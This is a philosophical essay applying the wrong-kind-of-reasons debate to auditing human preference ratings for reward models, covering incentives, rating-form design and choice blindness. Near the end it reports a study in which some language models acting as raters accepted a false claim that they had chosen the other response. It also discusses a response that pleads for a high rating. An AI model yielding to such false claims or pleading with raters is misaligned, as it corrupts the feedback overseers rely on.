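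Persson argues that both points support the sceptic. A fact about the mud, such as that it is good for the skin, gives you a reason to have an attitude towards the mud. By analogy, a fact about the desire for mud should give you a reason to have an attitude towards that desire, and wanting to have the desire is such an attitude. So we should expect the sceptic's verdict when a reward depends on the desire.

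Persson thinks that a reason to act is a reason to want, intend or try to act. If so, the good effects of an action are a reason to want to do it, just as the good effects of an attitude are a reason to want to have it. But someone who wants to flip a switch can usually just flip it, without looking for any further reason, whereas wanting to desire mud doesn't make someone desire it.

*All Reasons Are Fundamentally for Attitudes* (2022) defends more fully the idea that reasons for action are fundamentally reasons for intention. It argues from the fact that people can respond to reasons and can use them as premises in good reasoning. We sometimes speak of reasons for things that are neither actions nor attitudes, as when we tell someone with a marathon coming up that she has reason to be stronger. The paper treats this as a loose way of saying that she has reasons to want to be stronger and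 to do something about it. A sceptic can likewise treat "You have reason to want the mud" as loose talk.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's last objection is that scepticism only moves the problem. We no longer have to distinguish right-kind from wrong-kind reasons for approving, but we do have to distinguish reasons for approving from reasons for wanting to approve, without assuming that we know which objects are valuable. Gertken and Kiesewetter answer that everyone has this second task, because even a philosopher who accepts wrong-kind reasons has to say what makes something a reason for one response rather than another, if that is a fair thing to ask at all.

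That may be enough to defend the fitting-attitude account, but it doesn't help someone auditing ratings, who has a rater's comment and needs to know what it supports.

### What a consideration directly supports

Persson says what the difference is. His model is Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because believers stand to gain eternal bliss. Compare two pieces of reasoning:

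1. Nature shows signs of design. If it does, God exists. So God exists.
2. I will gain eternal bliss if and only if I believe in God. I want eternal bliss. So I want to believe in God.

The first argument ends in a belief that God exists, and the second in a desire to have that belief. Someone who accepts the premises of the second argument and reasons well will want to believe but won't yet believe, so Pascal advised people in her position to go to mass and act as if they believed.

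Persson calls a consideration a *primary* reason for an attitude if a person can respond to it directly with that attitude, without forming another attitude first, because she sees it as justifying the attitude. A *secondary* reason for an attitude is a primary reason for wanting to have it. Evidence of design is a primary reason to believe in God, and the promise of bliss is a secondary one. Likewise, the demon's threat is a secondary reason to desire the mud, because you can conclude from it that you want to have the desire. To avoid the wrong-kind-of-reasons problem, Persson defines value in terms of primary reasons only.

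A consideration can directly prompt an attitude without being the reason for it. If you tell Persson that you have just had an ice cream, he may immediately want one. Your remark made him think of how nice ice cream is, and he takes that, not your having had one, to justify his desire. The distinction also doesn't depend on how hard an attitude is to form. Heuer points out that it may be very difficult to believe that your best friend committed a terrible crime, but the evidence that she did is still the right kind of reason to believe it.

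Persson also raises a puzzle for anyone who thinks that a reason to want an attitude is always a reason to have it. Suppose the demon demands that you desire the mud on Friday of next week. You now have a reason to want to have that desire on Friday. It is unclear what it could mean to say that you also now have a reason to desire the mud on Friday, since the demon might drug you before then so that you forget his threat, and you couldn't then form the desire in response to the threat.

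The weak point in Persson's account is the idea of good practical reasoning, which he says is less well understood than good reasoning about facts. An inference about facts is valid if true premises guarantee a true conclusion, but desires aren't true or false. So someone who thinks that rewards are reasons for attitudes might say that "Wanting the mud will save me, so I'll want the mud" is good reasoning that people happen to be unable to carry out. To rule this out, Persson would need to say more about what makes an inference to a desire a good one.

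His account of what people do with secondary reasons is still useful. Someone who wants to have a belief or desire has to look for primary reasons for it, or avoid thinking about the reasons against it. A rater who would gain by approving of A can do this without being dishonest. She reads A generously, notices its detail, passes quickly over its mistake, and ends up believing that it is better. If an auditor asks her why, she will say that A is more detailed. That is a primary reason, and it is what convinced her, but she looked for it because of the bonus. An auditor who sorts raters' written reasons will never find the bonus in a case like this.

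### How a reason spreads to other things

Way (2012) gives a different argument for scepticism in *Transmission and the Wrong Kind of Reason*. We often have reason for one action or attitude because we have reason for another, as when a reason to visit Paris is also a reason to buy a ticket. Way calls this transmission. He observes that supposed wrong-kind reasons transmit very differently from other reasons, and he argues that scepticism best explains the difference.

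The saucer of mud can illustrate this. If you want the mud because it is good for your skin, you also have a reason to want a spoon to spread it with. If you have been told that a demon will hurt you unless you want the mud, that gives you no reason to want the spoon, because the demon doesn't care whether you get any mud. Suppose there is also a pill that makes people want mud. The threat is an excellent reason to take the pill, but the benefit to your skin is hardly a reason to take it, since you could just use the mud. So the benefit to your skin gives you a reason to seek means of getting the mud, while the threat gives you a reason to seek means of getting the desire. This is what we'd expect if the threat was only a reason to want the desire and bring it about.

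Ratings show a corresponding pattern. A rater who prefers A because it gives the right boiling point has a reason to want the user to receive A. A rater who picks A for the bonus has no such reason, but she has a reason to find out what other raters usually choose. Piller's polite boy fits the same pattern. So an auditor could ask which response the rater hopes the user will get, as well as which one she would rather receive herself.

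Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2012) published a critical summary of the argument in *Ethics Discussions at PEA Soup* the same year. Others have questioned the general principle behind it, that a reason to do something is always a reason to do whatever would help you do it. This seems too permissive, since it implies that if you have a reason to wake your neighbour, you have some reason to set fire to her house. A defender could reply that this reason exists but is massively outweighed. Way's contrast might also survive without the principle, since the difference between the spoon and the pill is clear enough in that case.

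### Reasons that bear on a question

Hieronymi reaches a similar verdict about the demon from a different starting point. In *The Wrong Kind of Reason* she blames the usual definition of a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude. Under that definition, the sceptic has no good way to exclude rewards. If a belief would advance my career, that fact counts in favour of my having it, just as the benefits of a lecture count in favour of my going. Adding that rewards fail to make a belief *rational* doesn't help, because in one sense believing something to save your life is very rational, and we would need to explain why that is the wrong sense.

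She proposes instead that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. The fact that her office is on the third floor is a reason only in relation to a question. If someone is deciding how to get there, it is a reason to take the lift, and if someone is wondering why students don't visit, it is the reason they don't.

Suppose you are wondering whether the butler committed a murder. The fact that he wanted revenge bears on that question. If this and other evidence convinces you that he did it, you have settled the question, and settling it this way *is* coming to believe that he did it. Hieronymi calls considerations that bear on this question *constitutive* reasons for the belief.

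Now suppose that gangsters will kill you unless you testify convincingly against the butler, and you are a terrible liar. It would be very good for you to believe that he is guilty. You can be completely convinced of this and still not believe he is guilty, because you have settled only the question of whether the belief would be good to have. Your conclusion is a belief *about* a belief. Hieronymi calls the threat an *extrinsic* reason for believing that the butler did it. It is also a constitutive reason for believing that this belief would be good to have.

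You might then act on the extrinsic reason by finding some way to make yourself believe the butler is guilty. Hieronymi allows that the belief would be justified in a sense, but only in the way that falling asleep or falling in love might be justified by its usefulness, because what you have justified is bringing the belief about.

Wanting and intending work similarly. If your team has to win tonight to reach the championship, you have a constitutive reason to want to win. If your teammates would be hurt to learn you didn't care, you have an extrinsic one. Persson thinks his primary and secondary reasons are probably the same as Hieronymi's constitutive and extrinsic reasons.

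### Why the two groups overlap

*The Wrong Kind of Reason* rejects reading Hieronymi's distinction as another version of Parfit's or Piller's, with constitutive reasons about the object and extrinsic reasons about the attitude, because a consideration can be about both. Evidence that a belief is true is usually also evidence that the belief is good to have, since true beliefs tend to be useful. If you complain that I don't intend to come to your party, you have pointed out something bad about my state of mind, but you may also have given me a reason to come.

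Another case of this kind is the propaganda candidate who arranged for you to benefit from believing that she is the best person for the job. The benefit is a fact about having the belief, but because she arranged it, it also bears on whether she is the best person. You settle that question in forming the belief, so for Hieronymi the benefit is a constitutive reason, even if it is also a reason of another kind.

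An extrinsic reason, then, is one that doesn't bear on the question. To identify extrinsic reasons, we first have to know what the question is, and we can't learn that from a reason's wording. Persson comes to the same conclusion about the demon who wants to be admired. You might make yourself admire him because he punishes people who don't, which is a secondary reason. Or you might admire him because you are impressed by such an effective punisher, which is a bad reason but a primary one. The same fact has a different place in your reasoning in each case. *Ambidextrous Reasons (or Why Reasons First’s Reasons Aren’t Facts)* argues more generally that some facts provide both right-kind and wrong-kind reasons for a single attitude, so no sorting of facts can be complete.

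Schroeder has criticised Hieronymi's solution, and Hieronymi defends it in *The Use of Reasons in Thought* by stressing that she and her critics mean different things by "reason". They mean something that counts in favour of an attitude, while she means something that bears on a question. In Schroeder's example, you are deciding whether to drive to Los Angeles and expect to get better information before you make up your mind. The expected information counts in favour of having no attitude yet, but it doesn't bear on whether to drive. Hieronymi's account may therefore class it as extrinsic, although it seems a good reason to wait.

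### Which question does approval settle?

The question you settle in forming a belief or intention is obvious. If you believe that it is raining, you have settled whether it is raining. For other attitudes, someone has to work out what the question is, and Hieronymi expects this to be slow and piecemeal. She has suggested that when you resent someone, you settle several questions at once: whether there was a real wrong, what standing the wrongdoer has, what standing you have, and whether the wrong still matters. An apology can address whether the wrong still matters, which is roughly how she understands forgiveness. The fact that resentment is bad for your health doesn't help answer any of these questions.

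Some attitudes settle no question of this kind. If someone asks you to imagine that there's no heaven, her request is a good reason to imagine it, and evidence about whether heaven exists is irrelevant. Hieronymi says that imagining is like an action in this way. Admiring and preferring seem different. If you ask a person why she prefers A, you can expect an answer other than that the preference is useful. So Hieronymi thinks preferring probably settles some question, but she doesn't say which.

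The obvious candidate for this question is whether the object is desirable, or good, but Persson points out that this would make the fitting-attitude account circular, since the account would explain value using reasons that bear on whether a thing is valuable. An auditor would face the same circularity. If preferring A settles whether A is better, she must already know what sorts of facts make one response better than another to identify the constitutive reasons.

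A developer writing a rating form can choose which question the rater answers and print it at the top, whereas philosophers have to discover which question an ordinary attitude settles.

### Asking about quality and gain separately

The sceptical view and Hieronymi's account lead to different changes to the form. The sceptical view suggests asking two separate questions. The *quality question*, about approving, might be "Which response better answers the request?" The *gain question*, about wanting to approve, might be "Would you gain or lose anything by approving of one of these responses, or by recording that you do?"

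In the bonus case, the rater should say she has no view when asked the quality question and mention the bonus when asked the gain question. The developer can then keep her rating out of the training data. This works only if the bonus doesn't depend on her answer to the quality question. If the company pays raters for agreeing with the majority on that question, she has the same reason as before to say A. The company also doesn't need the gain question to find out about a bonus it set up itself. The question is more useful for things the company can't see, such as whether a rater wrote the request herself or has a friend who built one of the models.

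The gain question is also useful for the rater who persuaded herself. She sincerely answers the quality question with A and says that A is more detailed. Nothing in that answer is suspicious, but her answer to the gain question shows that she had a motive to find merits in A. Editors and judges have to declare their interests for a similar reason. Others should know about an interest, even if no one assumes that the person who has it is wrong or lying.

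The developer might use the answers to recalculate the reward difference without the raters who have something to gain. Suppose again that 70 of 100 raters pick A, for a reward difference of about 0.85. Forty raters say that they would gain by approving of A, and all forty pick it. The other sixty say that they have nothing to gain, and thirty of them pick A. Among those sixty, the difference is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so all of A's advantage came from raters who said they would gain by approving of it. Those forty may still be right, since they might be the more experienced raters, who qualify for bonuses and also notice errors that the others miss.

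The comforting answer shows that the wording of the gain question matters. The bereaved rater might say that she gained something, because she felt better. But reading A made her feel better, and it would have done so even if she had then disapproved of it. She therefore had nothing to gain from approving, and on the sceptical view her comfort isn't a reason for wanting to approve. The developer would have to explain this on the form, perhaps by asking what the rater would gain from approving that she didn't already get from reading. Many raters will find that distinction hard to apply to themselves.

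With the offensive joke, the rater has nothing to gain from approving of either response. She doesn't want to be amused because she thinks it would be wrong. So the gain question has to cover moral reasons for wanting or not wanting an attitude, as well as benefits. Then she can report that A is funnier and that she would rather not find it funny. With a single choice, she could report only B, and a reward model trained on her choice would learn nothing about which joke was funny.

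This treats her qualm as a reason to want not to be amused, and so as irrelevant to whether A is funny. Jacobson would agree, but Gaut would say that she should have taken A's cruelty into account when she compared the jokes. The sceptical view is compatible with both positions, because it leaves open which facts are reasons for being amused.

### Replacing "Which do you prefer?"

Hieronymi's account suggests a change to the quality question itself. "Which do you prefer?" could lead one rater to settle which response she enjoyed, another to settle which she would like to receive, and a third to settle which the company would want its model to produce. Each could be entirely sincere and have good reasons, and the reasons would bear on different questions. The form should therefore state one question and ask for the considerations that settled it. (The single word "helpful" won't do, because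 raters read it differently.)

For each consideration, the auditor then supposes that the rater found it completely convincing. The consideration is constitutive if this would at least partly settle the stated question, and extrinsic if it would settle only whether A is a good thing to approve of or to click on.

| What the rater considered | Stated question | Does it bear on the question? |
|---|---|---|
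| Picking A will probably earn a bonus | Which response is more accurate? | No |
| A made her feel better | Which response would better console the user? | Yes |
| A made her feel better | Which response better explains the disease? | No |
| It would be wrong to laugh at A | Which joke is funnier? | Gaut and Jacobson disagree |
| It would be wrong to laugh at A | Which joke should the model send to the user? | Yes |
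| A low rating for A would hurt its author | Which response is more accurate? | No |
| A's plea made her want to rate it highly | Which response is a better specimen of manipulation? | Yes |

The two rows about comfort contain the same consideration but opposite verdicts, so a test based only on the reason, and not on the question, has trouble classifying comfort. "It made me feel better" is evidence that A consoles people, which matters only if the rater was judging consolation.

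The last row is the manipulation case, which Olson's test gets wrong. Stating the question gives the right verdict there, and also on the rater who picks an answer about a drug's dose because it made her laugh, since the joke has no bearing on whether the dose is right.

When the developer asks raters a specific question, such as which response is more accurate, she collects beliefs instead of preferences. It is clear which question a belief settles but unclear which one a preference settles, so she no longer has to work out what lies behind a rater's approval. If the question is narrow, she also avoids the circle. An auditor can see that a bonus has no bearing on which response gives the correct boiling point without knowing the boiling point or which response is better overall, though she does need to know in general what counts as evidence about boiling points.

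The test accepts both the features that make a response good and evidence of its quality, like the good reviews in Heuer's computer example. A rater who is told that a physicist checked response A has a constitutive reason to believe that A is accurate.

The form also needs a "can't tell" option for raters who haven't settled the question, such as the tired rater and the one waiting for a table of boiling points.

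No wording of the question can remove the incentive. A rater who wants the bonus can click on "A is more accurate" as easily as on "I prefer A", though she would then be saying something she doesn't believe. Some raters who would willingly click on the more popular answer might hesitate to do that, but others wouldn't. A developer could test the effect of the wording by showing the same pairs to two randomly chosen groups of raters, asking one group which response they prefer and the other which is more accurate. If the wording alone affects how they choose, the groups should differ most on pairs where the pleasanter response is less accurate. A difference would show that the wording matters, but not which raters were careless or which response was better.

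### Several questions and one reward

A narrow question covers only some of a response's qualities. Response A may be more accurate while B is much easier to follow, and the developer still has to give the reward model a single target. She can ask about accuracy and clarity separately and combine the answers. Suppose A scores 5 for accuracy and 2 for clarity, while B scores 3 and 5. If she adds the scores, B wins by 8 to 7. If she counts accuracy twice, A wins by 12 to 11.

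Even if the raters answer both questions perfectly and for the right kind of reasons, the choice between A and B still depends on the weights. Whoever sets the weights decides how much accuracy matters compared with clarity, and so partly decides what makes a response good. When the question was "Which do you prefer?", each rater made that decision herself, and nobody could see how. Now the developer makes it once for all of them, which lets people inspect the weights and argue about them. But the right balance may vary from request to request, and a rater who has just read a frightened patient's question may be better able to judge it than someone who fixed the weights months earlier.

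A developer could keep the overall choice and ask the narrow questions alongside it. If a rater says that B is more accurate and clearer but picks A overall, she had some other reason for her choice. It could be the bonus, or A's kindness, which the form didn't ask about. To tell which, the auditor has to know what the rater approved of in A.

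## The grounds for which the rater approves

We usually favour something for a particular feature. If you admire a colleague for her courage or like a café for its quiet, that feature is the *ground* of your attitude. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen build on this idea, suggesting that a right-kind reason must both justify the attitude and be the ground on which we are to hold it.

A person's courage passes this *dual-role test* because it gives us a reason to admire her and is also what we should admire her for. Likewise, if a wilderness is unspoiled, that is a reason to cherish it and is also what we should cherish about it.

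The hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good for its own sake, would be happier if she cared for her friend for his own sake, so she has a reason to care for him in that way. But caring for him on the ground that it makes her happy wouldn't make her happy. She has to care for him because of his kindness, his humour, or what they have been through together. Her happiness justifies her caring but isn't the ground of it, so it is a reason of the wrong kind. The same goes for Crisp's mud. To want the mud for its own sake, you would have to want it for something you like in it, perhaps its colour or texture, and not because of the demon's threat.

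Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add the requirement about grounds because favourable attitudes can lead directly to judgements of value. If you admire someone for her courage, you can directly judge that her courage makes her admirable. The hedonist can't move in this way from her own happiness to a judgement about what is good in her friend. *Fitting-Attitude Analyses* (2013), however, argues that the requirement doesn't help defenders of the fitting-attitude account.

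### Two questions for the auditor

An auditor can turn the test into two questions. What did the rater approve of response A for? And does that feature justify approving of A? The test itself concerns the ground on which people *should* approve, and the audit replaces this with the ground on which the rater did approve.

In the Everest case, the rater approves of A for its accuracy, and accuracy justifies approving of an answer to a factual question. In the bonus case, she has a reason to click on A, but the money isn't something she likes about the response, so it is not a ground. The tired rater has no ground.

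Unlike Parfit's distinction, the dual-role test gives the same result for the plea however one describes it. If the auditor asks the rater what she likes about A as an answer, she won't mention the plea. The plea therefore gives her a reason to rate A highly but isn't her ground for approving of it, so the test correctly classes it as the wrong kind of reason.

These verdicts are about reasons, but the auditor has to decide what to do with ratings. For the rater who talked herself into approving of A, the bonus fails the test, and A's detail, which is now her ground for approving, passes. The auditor still can't tell from this whether to keep her rating.

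Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that a ground can fail to justify an attitude in two ways. The object may lack the feature, as when a rater approves of the answer "100 °C" for its accuracy but the boiling point is different. Or the feature may not be a good reason for the attitude, as when she approves of an answer about a drug's dose for its jokes. The auditor can catch the second mistake if she knows what sort of answer the user needed, but she has to look up the boiling point to catch the first.

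She also can't judge grounds one at a time. Courage is normally a reason for admiration, but perhaps not in a murderer. Similarly, detail counts in favour of a correct answer but may only make a false one more convincing. One object can also have features that call for opposite attitudes. If someone is brave but deceitful, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen suggest that we admire her for her courage and despite her deceitfulness. The rater who read the cruel joke could say that she likes it for being funny, despite its cruelty, but she can't express that reservation by choosing between A and B.

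### Approval without a ground

Some attitudes aren't focused on any feature. People often describe romantic love as unconditional, for example. Your wife's charm may have caused you to love her and may be a good reason to, but it isn't what you love her *for*. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that her charm also gives you a reason to cherish her for being charming, so under the test, it can still count as part of her value.

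This reply is enough for a theory of value, which needs only a reason for the focused attitude, but it doesn't help an auditor whose rater says that response A "just reads better". A's clarity may have produced the rater's approval, and would justify it, even though she never noticed the clarity as a separate feature. An auditor who insists on a stated ground would then throw out a good rating.

Other causes of approval have nothing to do with the response. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that raters' preferences may shift when they work long periods in stressful or distressing conditions. The data would then reflect the raters' state as well as their judgements of quality. They present this as a possibility to audit for, not an established effect. If it happens, a distressed rater might start to favour gentle answers and sincerely give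 gentleness as her ground. Neither of the auditor's questions would reveal the distress.

Beliefs usually have no ground in this sense either. If your cat comes in soaking wet and you conclude that it is raining, the cat is not part of that belief. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen therefore adapt the test for beliefs by asking whether the reason is a premise from which you infer the belief. The wet cat is such a premise. But suppose your life would be more bearable if you believed that a serious problem had a solution. You can't infer from this that it has one.

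The version of the test for beliefs suits a rating form about which response is more accurate, because the auditor can ask what the rater inferred her answer from.

### Admiring the demon for his threat

For a long time, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen thought that the dual-role test dealt adequately with the problem. Then Folke Tersman gave them a counterexample. Suppose the demon who wants admiration for himself demands that you admire him precisely for his determination to punish you if you don't. His determination then has both roles, since it gives you a strong reason to admire him and is also what you are to admire him for, even though it makes him worse.

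They had already considered a demon who orders you to want the mud for its own sake, because wanting it that way will protect you. That case didn't worry them much, because no sane person could have such a desire. Tersman's demon asks for something easier to imagine, since people are sometimes drawn to frightening and malicious characters.

Stephen Darwall doubts that people could do even this. He accepts that you can admire someone for being threatening, but not that you can admire him because he will harm you if you don't. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that some people may be capable of masochistic admiration. They add that the counterexample works as long as such admiration is conceptually possible, even if no human being could feel it.

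Darwall's doubt matters more for ratings than for the theory of value, because a developer can ignore approval that no human being could feel. But a plea can produce similar approval by ordinary means. Suppose the plea at the end of A touches a soft-hearted rater. When the auditor asks what she approved of A for, she says she liked A's openness about what a low rating would do. If the plea is true, it also gives her a reason to approve of A, because approving will spare someone pain. The plea is then both her ground and a justification, so it passes the test. Darwall could say that she admires the openness and not the threatened harm, but her answers to the auditor's two questions don't show which of the two she admires.

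### What an attitude is concerned with

D'Arms suggested a way to repair the test, based on his observation that many attitudes have a characteristic concern. To be ashamed of something, you have to see it as a weakness of yours. To be amused by something, you have to see it as incongruous, and to admire someone for a trait, you have to see the trait as a strength or an achievement. On his version, a right-kind reason has to justify the attitude by addressing that concern.

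If you admire Tersman's demon for his determination, you see his determination as a strength. But your admiration is justified only by your interest in avoiding punishment, which has nothing to do with whether he is strong, so the reason is of the wrong kind. An auditor could apply the repair by asking why the rater's ground counts in favour of the response. For example, the soft-hearted rater likes the plea for its openness, but the plea justifies approval only because a low rating would hurt someone.

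Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen have two worries about this. The first is that "strength" and "weakness" may be evaluative words, in which case the account explains one value in terms of another, though they think it might be possible to describe the concerns in neutral language. The second is that desire and preference don't seem to have a characteristic concern. You can prefer one thing to another for any feature, so Tersman's demon could demand a preference instead of admiration. D'Arms and Jacobson could accept this, since they would explain value in terms of emotions and leave out desire and preference. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this restriction would make the fitting-attitude account much less attractive.

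In many rating tasks, raters only state a preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how AI models should use what they remember about a user, participants compared two responses and chose the one they would prefer to receive. They answered on a five-point scale and could add a note to explain their choice. The instructions emphasised overall preference and didn't tell them to favour the more personalised response. A participant could therefore prefer one response because it was shorter, because it mentioned her daughter's name, or because it contained her lucky number. An auditor who read her note would have no basis for rejecting any of these grounds, because the instructions didn't specify what the preference should be based on.

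When ten participants repeated the task three days later, they favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The question was so open that someone could change her mind in three days without having made a mistake either time.

A developer could instead ask about an attitude that has a concern. "Which response would you trust more?" is about reliability, and "Which joke amused you more?" is about what is funny. A plea for pity has no bearing on whether an answer is reliable, even if it moves the rater. But no single attitude of this kind covers everything that makes a response good, just as no narrow question named on the form does.

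### Taking fittingness as basic

There may be overwhelming reason to admire the demon, but admiration still doesn't fit him. This suggests explaining value in terms of fittingness, as Brentano and Ewing did, without defining fittingness in terms of reasons. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen see a dilemma in this. If we leave fittingness unexplained, it is at least as troublesome as value. If we explain a fitting attitude as one that matches the object's value, the account is circular.

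In *Fittingness First*, McHugh and Way (2016) treat fittingness as basic and use it to explain both value and reasons. They argue that fittingness isn't the same thing as value, because beliefs can be fitting too. If a demon will kill you unless you believe that the moon is made of cheese, the belief is still unfitting, and this has nothing to do with the value of what you believe. On their view, each attitude has its own standard. The standard for belief is truth, while the standard for admiration includes features such as humility and concern for others, which the demon lacks.

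McHugh and Way define a reason as a premise of good reasoning, and good reasoning, roughly, as reasoning that leads from fitting attitudes to further fitting attitudes. If you believe that a sculpture is elegant, you can reason from this to admiring it. If you believe that a demon will destroy the world unless everyone admires him, you can reason to wanting to admire him but not to admiring him. So his threat is not a reason to admire him at all. The sceptics drew the same conclusion, but McHugh and Way add an account of good reasoning, which Persson's version needed.

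Their account also helps with second-hand evidence. Suppose Jane, who is reliable, tells you that Jill is admirable. McHugh and Way say that Jane's testimony isn't itself a reason to admire Jill, because you first have to come to believe that Jill is admirable. Similarly, if a rater says she approved of A because a physicist had checked it, the auditor should ask what the check led her to believe about A. Her ground is probably A's accuracy, and the physicist's check is her evidence for it.

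None of this gives the auditor a procedure for sorting reasons. She can't tell whether the step from "A contains a plea" to approving of A is good reasoning unless she already knows whether approval would be fitting, which is what she was trying to find out. A written standard for preference would help, but McHugh and Way don't supply one.

They do make a suggestion, which they call very speculative, about where such standards come from. Wanting a beer can lead you to intend to go to the fridge. Whether that intention is fitting depends partly on whether the beer would be pleasant or unhealthy, which also bears on whether it was fitting to want the beer. By analogy, the standard for preferring an answer might depend on what the user will do with it. A climber who accepts "70 °C" will cook her rice for longer, which makes sense only if the answer is true. Raters could usefully consider how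 an answer will be used, but they would still have to judge which actions are fitting.

Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Reasons or Fittingness First?*, argues that starting from fittingness has no advantage over starting from reasons. McHugh and Way object that if reasons are basic, nobody can explain the sceptics' principle that people must be able to respond to a reason. But McHugh and Way must also assume that the good effects of admiring something never make it fitting to admire it. According to Cosker-Rowland, they can explain this only by appealing to the nature of fittingness, and a defender of reasons could similarly appeal to the nature of reasons.

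Cosker-Rowland also defends a test that an auditor could use more directly. A reason is of the wrong kind if it depends on the further consequences of a particular person having the attitude. The test specifies a particular person because of cases like Modest Millie, who would be embarrassed to learn that you admired her. Her embarrassment would be a consequence of your admiration, but it also shows her modesty, which is a right-kind reason to admire her. She would be just as admirable if someone else's admiration embarrassed her. By contrast, if the demon's punishment depended only on whether your neighbour admired him, you would have no reason to admire him yourself.

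So the auditor can ask whether the rater would still have her reason if the consequence depended on someone else's approval. If we again count recording approval as approving, the bonus fails this test because she would earn nothing by picking A. The plea also fails because her rating would no longer hurt anyone. The test also gives the correct result for Tersman's demon, whose threat matters to you only if it depends on your own admiration.

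This test works even in the case of the company that asked for a sample of emotional manipulation, which was a problem for Olson's test. The plea's effect on readers counts in A's favour whether the plea works on this rater or on somebody else. But the test doesn't rule out bad reasons that are unrelated to the consequences of approving, such as liking an answer about dosage for its jokes.

### Whether raters can report their grounds

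The dual-role procedure depends on what raters say they approved of, and psychologists have long had evidence that people are bad at reporting this. In a classic 1977 example from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people instead cited differences they thought they had seen.

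In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces and then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a similar experiment with AI responses. Fifty people recruited through the research platform Prolific each picked the better response in 20 pairs from a public set of preference data. For ten of the pairs, a new page then showed one response under a heading that said the participant had selected it, and asked for a justification. On four of these ten pages, the response shown was the one the participant had rejected. The pages had no A or B label and did not show the other response.

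Participants reported a swap on only 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never reported one. One participant had chosen a response explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The next page showed a response that said Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The true rate of blindness may be lower than 91%. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that this was not the response they had selected. Someone who suspected a technical fault might have filled in the box without mentioning it. Nine participants who had reported no swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu also cites pupil measurements by Grassi and colleagues (2025), which suggest that people sometimes register a swap without reporting it. And some justifications matched the response the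 participant had originally chosen, so at least part of the original ground for approval seems to have remained.

The 91% also isn't an estimate of how often raters give false explanations, since nobody swaps the responses in an ordinary rating task. A participant might have chosen for a good reason and forgotten it by the next page. But the experiment suggests that people can write a plausible justification from whatever text is in front of them. Wu found no difference in length or timing between the justifications for undetected swaps and genuine ones, so an auditor couldn't use either to pick out the invented ones.

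A rater who writes "A is more detailed" has probably named a feature that she thinks justifies approving of A, even if she thought of it only after approving. Her comment helps the auditor somewhat in judging whether the approval is justified, but it is weak evidence that she approved of A because of its detail.

Raters' general opinions may not reveal their grounds either. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts by human authors with versions paraphrased by a language model. They tended to prefer the paraphrased versions, especially for clarity and excitement, although a subgroup expressed generally negative attitudes to writing by language models. These raters weren't being inconsistent if they couldn't tell which version was which, but an auditor who inferred their grounds from their opinions would have predicted the wrong choices.

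Wu also tested fifteen language models that a developer might use in place of human raters, all older than today's leading models. Each model chose a response and explained its choice, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Four models accepted it significantly more often when their first answer contained no written explanation. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

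A developer could also ask human raters for their grounds earlier. Wu recommends that raters state their criteria before they commit to a choice. Raters could also mark the sentence that decided their choice while both responses are still on the screen. They would then rely less on memory, though they could still mark a sentence that had played no part.

The stockings experiment suggests a way to check for this. The developer could occasionally show a rater the same response twice, labelled A and B, with "can't tell" as an option. If she picks A and says it is more accurate, she has invented her ground.

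## The rating as an act, and the reasons all raters share

A rater can know what she likes about response A and still click on B. What she likes about A is her reason for approving of it. Approval is an attitude, but the developer records only the click. Parfit's distinction and the dual-role test both classify reasons for attitudes. They apply to a click only if the rater uses it to report her actual attitude, and a bonus can give her a reason to misreport it.

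### From the response to the click

When a rating is sincere, the rater reads response A, comes to approve of it, and clicks on it because she approves. Flattery affects the approval. The story writer really does like the response that praises her gift, and her click reports this honestly. A bonus usually affects only the click. If the company cancelled it, the rater in the bonus case might toss a coin instead, and her opinion of the two responses would be the same as before. (The exception is a rater who has talked herself into preferring A for the sake of the bonus. Her click is sincere.)

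A click can also differ from approval when nobody is paying the rater to make it. The rater who finds the cruel joke funnier clicks on the harmless one because she thinks she should. The tired rater clicks without approving of either response. So a rating, whether odd or sensible, doesn't show that the rater holds the matching opinion, or any opinion at all.

Approval may involve more than a judgement. Sharadin (2016), in *Reasons Wrong and Right*, argues against Hieronymi's account that settling a question never amounts to admiring or fearing something. Admiring a generous woman, for example, takes more than judging that she is generous. If approval is also partly a feeling, a rater could settle every question on the form in A's favour and still not approve of A. A developer can avoid this difficulty by asking for a belief, such as which response is more accurate, though she still needs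 the rater to click in accordance with that belief.

### Reasons for attitudes and reasons for clicking

Hieronymi doesn't claim that her account covers actions. Settling a question can produce a belief, but settling whether to prepare dinner, as she explains in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, gives you only an intention to prepare it, which you may fail to carry out. She concludes that ordinary actions have no constitutive reasons. Clicking on A is an ordinary action, and both A's accuracy and the bonus bear on whether to do it, so her distinction can't separate these two reasons.

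She allows an exception for actions that we identify by the reasons behind them, such as kind or spiteful ones. Someone who lends her neighbour a car only to make him feel indebted has lent him a car but hasn't been kind. A developer could similarly decide that a click counts as a *judgement* only if the rater makes it because of how the responses compare. A click made for the bonus would then not be a judgement. This usage is reasonable, but we can't tell from the record which clicks are judgements.

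Schroeder (2008), in *Value and the Right Kind of Reason*, objects that Parfit's distinction is similarly limited, because it covers only mental states that have objects. Gertken and Kiesewetter explain why it is hard to extend to actions. The object of a desire is what you want, but the object of an action can't be what you do, because that is the action itself. Treating the click as a report of approval doesn't help in the bonus case, because the rater has no approval to report.

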